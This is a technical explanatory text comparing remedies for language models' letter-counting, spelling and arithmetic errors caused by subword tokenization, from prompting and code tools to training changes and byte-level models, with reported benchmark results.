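The right remedy depends on what caused the error and who is trying to fix it. A user can change only the prompt. A developer who builds an application around a model can also have a program answer some of the questions. Companies that train models can change the training text or the embeddings, and those that design a new model can avoid subword tokens altogether. Remedies that take more work don't always fix more errors.

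### Asking the model to spell first

A user can ask the model to write a word with spaces between the letters, or with one letter per numbered line, before it answers. Each letter then becomes its own token, which the model can read at every later step. The model can count the r's in "s t r a w b e r r y" without recalling which letters token 101830 contains. Numbered lines also show each letter's position, which helps with questions that are harder for models than counting.

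*TASE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, includes one example in which working in steps helped. Asked how many p's are in "rope-a-dope polyposis all-optical", GPT-3.5 answered six. When it counted word by word, it got two, two and one, and gave the correct total of five. Counting by word was enough in this case, even though the model never wrote out the letters separately.

Better evidence comes from *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which tested a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the 14 tasks of CUTE. The model scored 75.2% when it answered directly and 89.4% when it reasoned first. On 15 tasks with Chinese characters, reasoning raised its score from 54.4% to 87.8%. Without reasoning, it spelled all 400 words in CUTE's spelling task correctly but inserted letters into a word correctly only 21.2% of the time. It had evidently learned the spellings but failed to use them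 in direct answers, which is the problem that spelling words out addresses.

Open-ended reasoning is an inefficient way to get this benefit. When Qwen reasoned about how to delete a word from a sentence, it used 3,306 tokens on average and hit the length limit in 36 of 100 cases, although it was right 96.8% of the time without reasoning. A specific instruction to spell uses far fewer tokens, since spelling a ten-letter word takes only 10 to 20.

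The method fails if the spelling is wrong. A model that writes "s t r a w b e r y" and counts correctly will answer two, and the visible working will make the answer look checked. The risk is greater for words with several tokens. If errors on different tokens are independent, the single-token accuracies that Hiraoka and Inui measured imply that LLaMA3-8B would spell a three-token word correctly about 84% of the time and Amber-6.7B about 20%. An application can catch these mistakes by removing the spaces from the spelling and comparing the result with the original word.

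A correct spelling doesn't guarantee a correct count either, as the voice mode showed with "seventeen".

### Sending exact work to code

A program reads the characters themselves and counts them reliably, so it avoids both hidden letters and poor counting. The developer's main decision is whether to let the model choose when to use it. Suppose a model answers 60% of letter questions correctly by itself and 99% with a program, but uses the program only 95% of the time. It gets about 3% of the questions wrong (0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%), and about two-thirds of those errors occur when it skips the program. A rule that sends every letter question to the program would reduce the error rate to 1%.

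A rule of this kind could cover letter counts, positions, reversals, sums, differences between dates and comparisons of identifiers. The model still has to work out which word and letter the user means, so the application should check that the word the model passes to the program appears in the user's message. The application should also insert the program's result into the reply rather than have the model copy it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes miscopied correct results from its code tool.

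Code can also compute something slightly different from what the user asked for. In Python, `"Mississippi".count("m")` returns 0 because the only m is a capital. The length of "café" is four or five depending on whether the text stores the accent separately. A numerical comparison correctly finds 9.9 larger than 9.11, but software version 9.11 comes after 9.9. Sums of money need decimal arithmetic because Python's floating-point arithmetic gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. Developers can test for these cases once, whereas a model's counting errors are much harder to predict.

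For names, one remedy is an exact lookup. If a user asks about a drug, the application can search a database for the name as the user typed it. If there is no match, it can ask the user to confirm the spelling instead of letting the model describe a drug with a similar name. This helps whether the model misread the name or never learned the facts, but it requires a reliable database, and users who make typos must answer an extra question.

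Fixed functions for counting and arithmetic take very little compute. A model that writes its own programs can answer more questions, but the developer needs a secure environment to run those programs.

### Prompts that end inside a token

Developers who run open models can also fix a narrower problem without retraining. In training data tokenized with the toy vocabulary, "lo" is never followed by "w". If a prompt ends in "lo", a model trained on that data will therefore assign a low probability to "w" as the next letter, even though "low" is a common word.

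*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this distortion with a method for generating text byte by byte from an existing model. The method could help an autocomplete tool handle half-typed words. But the model still processes subword tokens internally, so the method doesn't give it access to the individual letters it needs for counting.

### Training on several segmentations

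Developers can train a model on the same words split into different tokens. BPE-dropout, a method from 2020, makes the tokenizer skip some merges at random. If it skips the merge of "lo" and "w", for example, "lowest" becomes lo + w + est. The model then has to predict the same text from different pieces, which teaches it how the pieces relate.

*StochasTok* is simpler. It tokenizes the text normally, then picks tokens at random and splits each into two smaller tokens from the same vocabulary. By default, it makes 100 attempts to split a token for every 1,000 tokens, so the training text becomes at most 10% longer. BPE-dropout is hard to add to a finished model because it can produce pieces that the final vocabulary no longer contains, but *StochasTok* avoids this by using only tokens in that vocabulary.

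In one study, researchers trained three versions of a 50-million-parameter model, one each with default tokenization, BPE-dropout and random splitting. They then fine-tuned each on word games, such as choosing which of four words contains the most n's. Only the model trained with random splitting reached near-perfect accuracy, although all three were fine-tuned with default tokenization. A model that had already trained for 30,000 steps with default tokenization needed only 2,000 more steps with random splitting to do about as well. More training with default tokenization didn't have this effect, so the varied segmentations must have made the difference.

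Random splitting also helped with addition. A model trained on single characters quickly learned to add but failed when the researchers tokenized the questions differently. A model trained with random splitting reached near-perfect accuracy with all four tokenizations they tried.

Varied segmentation may bring larger models little benefit on ordinary input. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on the same word games. It scored 94.0% when trained and tested on default tokens, and between 92.8% and 96.2% on default input when trained with various kinds of random segmentation. Fine-tuning on the games had already solved most of the problem, and varied segmentation mainly made the model more robust to unusual tokens.

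That robustness matters most if an attacker can choose the tokens. When the researchers searched for the segmentations most likely to cause an error, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%. The best model in this test still scored 69.6%. Users of text-only hosted services can't carry out this attack directly.

The timing of the variation can matter too. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) tested BPE-dropout on models for languages with little training text. Results were usually best with dropout in both pretraining and fine-tuning. With dropout only in fine-tuning, some models did worse than with ordinary tokenization, particularly when data was scarce. Llama had seen far more text before fine-tuning, which may explain why introducing variation only at that stage didn't hurt it.

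None of these methods slows down the finished model, which can keep using default tokens. But the evidence that they help with letters and sums comes mostly from small models or from models fine-tuned on the test tasks, and the experiments don't show whether the methods prevent mix-ups between rare names.

### Practising on letters

Training text rarely spells words out, so another option is to add exercises that do. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) generated about 75 million tokens of exercises such as spelling words, reversing them and swapping their letters. These made up only 0.04% of the training mix and used none of the words in CUTE's test set.

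The researchers trained Olmo 3, an ordinary subword model with 7 billion parameters, on part of this mix. Its average score on CUTE and EXECUTE, a multilingual version of CUTE, rose from 56.0% to 71.0%. The EXECUTE score rose by 14 points even though all the exercises were in English, so the model seems to have learned something general about characters. It may also have learned the style of the questions, since the researchers generated the exercises with CUTE's code.

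This is a large gain for so little text, and it requires no change to the tokenizer. The same training lowered the model's maths score from 55.3% to 49.8%, but the rest of the training mix is a more likely cause than the exercises. A developer should still retest the model's other abilities.

### Adding spelling to the embeddings

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* gives the model the spelling directly. Besides the usual embedding for each token, the model learns one for each of the 256 possible bytes. The embedding it uses for a token *t* is

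*e*(*t*) = ½ × [ *e*_token(*t*) + (1/*α*) × Σ R*ᵢ* *e*_byte(*bᵢ*) ],

where the sum covers the token's first 16 bytes. R*ᵢ* rotates the embedding of the byte in position *i*, so that an r in first place looks different from an r in third place. The constant *α* keeps the two halves about equally large. For the toy token "low", the model averages the token's own embedding with a combination of the embeddings for l, o and w.

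The researchers trained pairs of models, one with the added spellings and one without, at sizes from about 40 to 800 million parameters. The table shows the largest pair's results when the models were given three solved examples first.

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter in a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% |

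Counting improved substantially, but the model was still wrong nearly three times out of four. On the reversal task, both models usually wrote the word forwards. Access to the letters is evidently not enough for a model to count or reverse them reliably.

The change also improved general language modelling by about as much as 8% more training compute would have. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on correct spelling. The correct spellings reduced the test loss from 2.912 to 2.897, while giving each token the spelling of a randomly chosen token reduced it to 2.901, about three-quarters of the gain. The researchers reported only the loss for the random spellings, so this comparison doesn't cast doubt on the gain in letter counting.

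The method adds almost no computation, but a developer currently has to train a model from scratch to use it. The researchers haven't tried adding spellings to an already trained model, and they warn that the benefit may disappear in larger models.

### Converting an existing model to bytes

A byte-level model has no multi-letter tokens to hide a word's spelling. Training one from the start discards what developers have already invested in a subword model. Byteification avoids this by converting the existing model. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that Nature had published the method as "Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes", and reported that the conversion takes less than 1% of the usual training.

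The preprint by Minixhofer and colleagues describes how Bolmo, the converted version of Olmo 3, processes text:

1. A small network reads the bytes one at a time. For "lowest", it reads l, o, w, e, s and t.
2. Another component looks one byte ahead and groups the bytes into patches, such as low and est.
3. The original model's main layers process one representation per patch.
4. A second small network turns the result into predictions of the next byte.

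Bolmo's developers first train the new parts to imitate the original model, whose main layers stay fixed. They then train everything together on about 39 billion tokens. Bolmo learns to place its patch boundaries where the old tokenizer would have split the text, and it keeps the old token embeddings as an extra input. The main layers therefore still work on token-sized chunks, but the model builds each chunk from its letters.

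Reports differ on how much this helps. *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進* (何, 2026), a news article on the Nature study, gives scores on character tasks of 78.1 for Bolmo and 54.3 for Olmo 3, while the preprint gives 75.1 and 56.0. The preprint also includes the Olmo 3 model that was trained further on Bolmo's data, so readers can separate the effect of bytes from that of the letter exercises.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, trained further | Bolmo |
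|---|---|---|---|
| Character tasks | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Maths | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Working program on the first try (HumanEval) | 49.0 | 42.4 | 40.6 |
| Working program within 16 tries (HumanEval) | 71.1 | 64.9 | 74.7 |
| Trivia from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 60.3 | 63.1 | 56.8 |

Further training of the subword model produced 15.0 of the 19.1 points that Bolmo gained on character tasks, so the switch to bytes accounts for only about four. The switch also doesn't explain most of the losses in maths and first-try code, which the further training largely reproduced. On trivia, however, Bolmo did worse than both versions of Olmo 3. This suggests that bytes may not prevent false claims about rare names, although it is only one test.

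Bolmo writes about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for the original model. Developers can also reuse work done on the original. When the researchers added the weight changes from an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 to Bolmo, its score for following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4% without further training. According to 何, the Nature study also covers converted versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3, with models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

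Zhang and colleagues went further with Qwen3.8-27B and removed the patches too. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and retrained it to process one byte at a time. The training took about 1,430 GPU-hours, not counting generating the training data.

| Task | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE, direct answers | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| CUTE, with reasoning | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Inserting letters, direct answers | 21.2% | 44.2% |
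| Choosing a Chinese character with the same sound | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| Counting the strokes in a Chinese character | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Grade-school maths, with reasoning | 97.0% | 93.0% |

The byte version lost most of its advantage on CUTE when both models reasoned. The original model with reasoning also beat the byte version without it, so a developer who can accept the extra tokens may not need to convert the model. Counting and locating Chinese characters remained difficult. On four such tasks, the original scored between 6% and 23% with direct answers and the byte version between 25% and 37%. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so these tasks involve more than counting tokens, but poor counting probably explains part of the difficulty.

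The conversion damaged some of the knowledge tied to the model's old tokens, and reasoning didn't restore it. A character such as 河 used to be a single token, and the model had to relearn facts about it from three bytes. When the model chose among characters by sound, 71 of its 85 wrong answers were the first option, which suggests that it was guessing.

On the same hardware, the byte version wrote Chinese about a quarter as fast as the original. It also needed a filter to block invalid byte combinations. With the filter, it miscopied one of 24,252 Chinese characters, compared with three for the original. Unlike the Bolmo experiment, this one didn't include a subword model trained further on the same data, so some of the gains on character tasks may come from the training text.

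### Models trained on bytes from the start

Earlier byte-level models show that using bytes doesn't by itself ensure good spelling. Minixhofer and colleagues tested three that were trained from scratch, with roughly 7 to 10 billion parameters each. The models scored between 47.3 and 49.3 on the character tasks, below the original Olmo 3's 56.0. The researchers suggest that Olmo 3 did better despite using tokens because it was trained on far more text.

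The case for training from scratch rests more on efficiency. In October 2026, Cartesia published *From Tokens to Bytes I*, which describes models called H-Nets that learn how to group bytes. One matched an open-source model with 3 billion parameters with a tenth of the compute and data. If that holds for larger models, developers may switch to bytes for reasons unrelated to spelling. Spelling still needs to be tested separately, because an older H-Net scored at most 24.2% on CUTE, while a subword model of similar size scored 27.5%.

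Developers can also train a new byte-level model to imitate a subword model's predictions. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* predicts that, with enough training, this can raise the best performance a small model can reach.

### Whether calibration improves too

Studies of these remedies mainly report accuracy, test loss and speed, and don't establish that any remedy makes a model's confidence more reliable. The clearest improvement in calibration described earlier came from training a model to state its confidence, but that study didn't test spelling.

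A remedy can lower calibration error without making a model's stated confidence any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If Qwen3.8-27B stated 95% confidence on every CUTE question, conversion to bytes would reduce its expected calibration error from 19.8 to 11.0 points simply because accuracy rose from 75.2% to 84.0%. Its stated confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers, so an evaluator should report AUROC as well.

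Averaging probabilities over bytes causes the same distortion as averaging them over the pieces of a split name. It is therefore fairer to compare a byte-level model with a subword model by the share of each model's sampled answers that agree.

### Matching the remedy to the error

For most applications, code and exact lookups are the best first choice because they work even when the diagnosis is uncertain. Changes to training make more sense for a developer who needs a model to handle characters well across many tasks. The table assumes the evaluator has already run the tests for each kind of error.

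| Error | First remedy | Option for those who train models | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter count because the model didn't use the spelling | Code, or spelling the word out | Letter exercises, varied segmentations, spelling in embeddings or bytes | The model spells the word wrongly |
| Wrong letter count after a correct spelling | Code | Practice in counting; new tokens are unlikely to help | The program treats capitals or accents differently from the user |
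| Wrong letter position or reversal | Code, or numbered letters | Letter exercises or bytes | Long strings remain difficult without code |
| Wrong long sum | Code, or separators if code isn't available | Single-digit tokens or varied segmentations | The model copies a number wrongly |
| Misread date | Separators and a date program | Training on more date formats | The order of day and month is unclear |
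| 9.11 rated above 9.9 | Code that compares decimals | Practice in comparing decimals | The user meant version numbers |
| Miscopied identifier | Exact comparison with the original | Bytes may help, but need testing | The copy is right but the search finds the wrong record |
| Name that contains a glitch token | Replacement tokens in an open model, or a different spelling in a hosted one | Bytes | The model reads the name but doesn't know the facts |
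| Rare name confused with a common one | Exact lookup and more context | More training text about the rare name | The database is wrong or incomplete |
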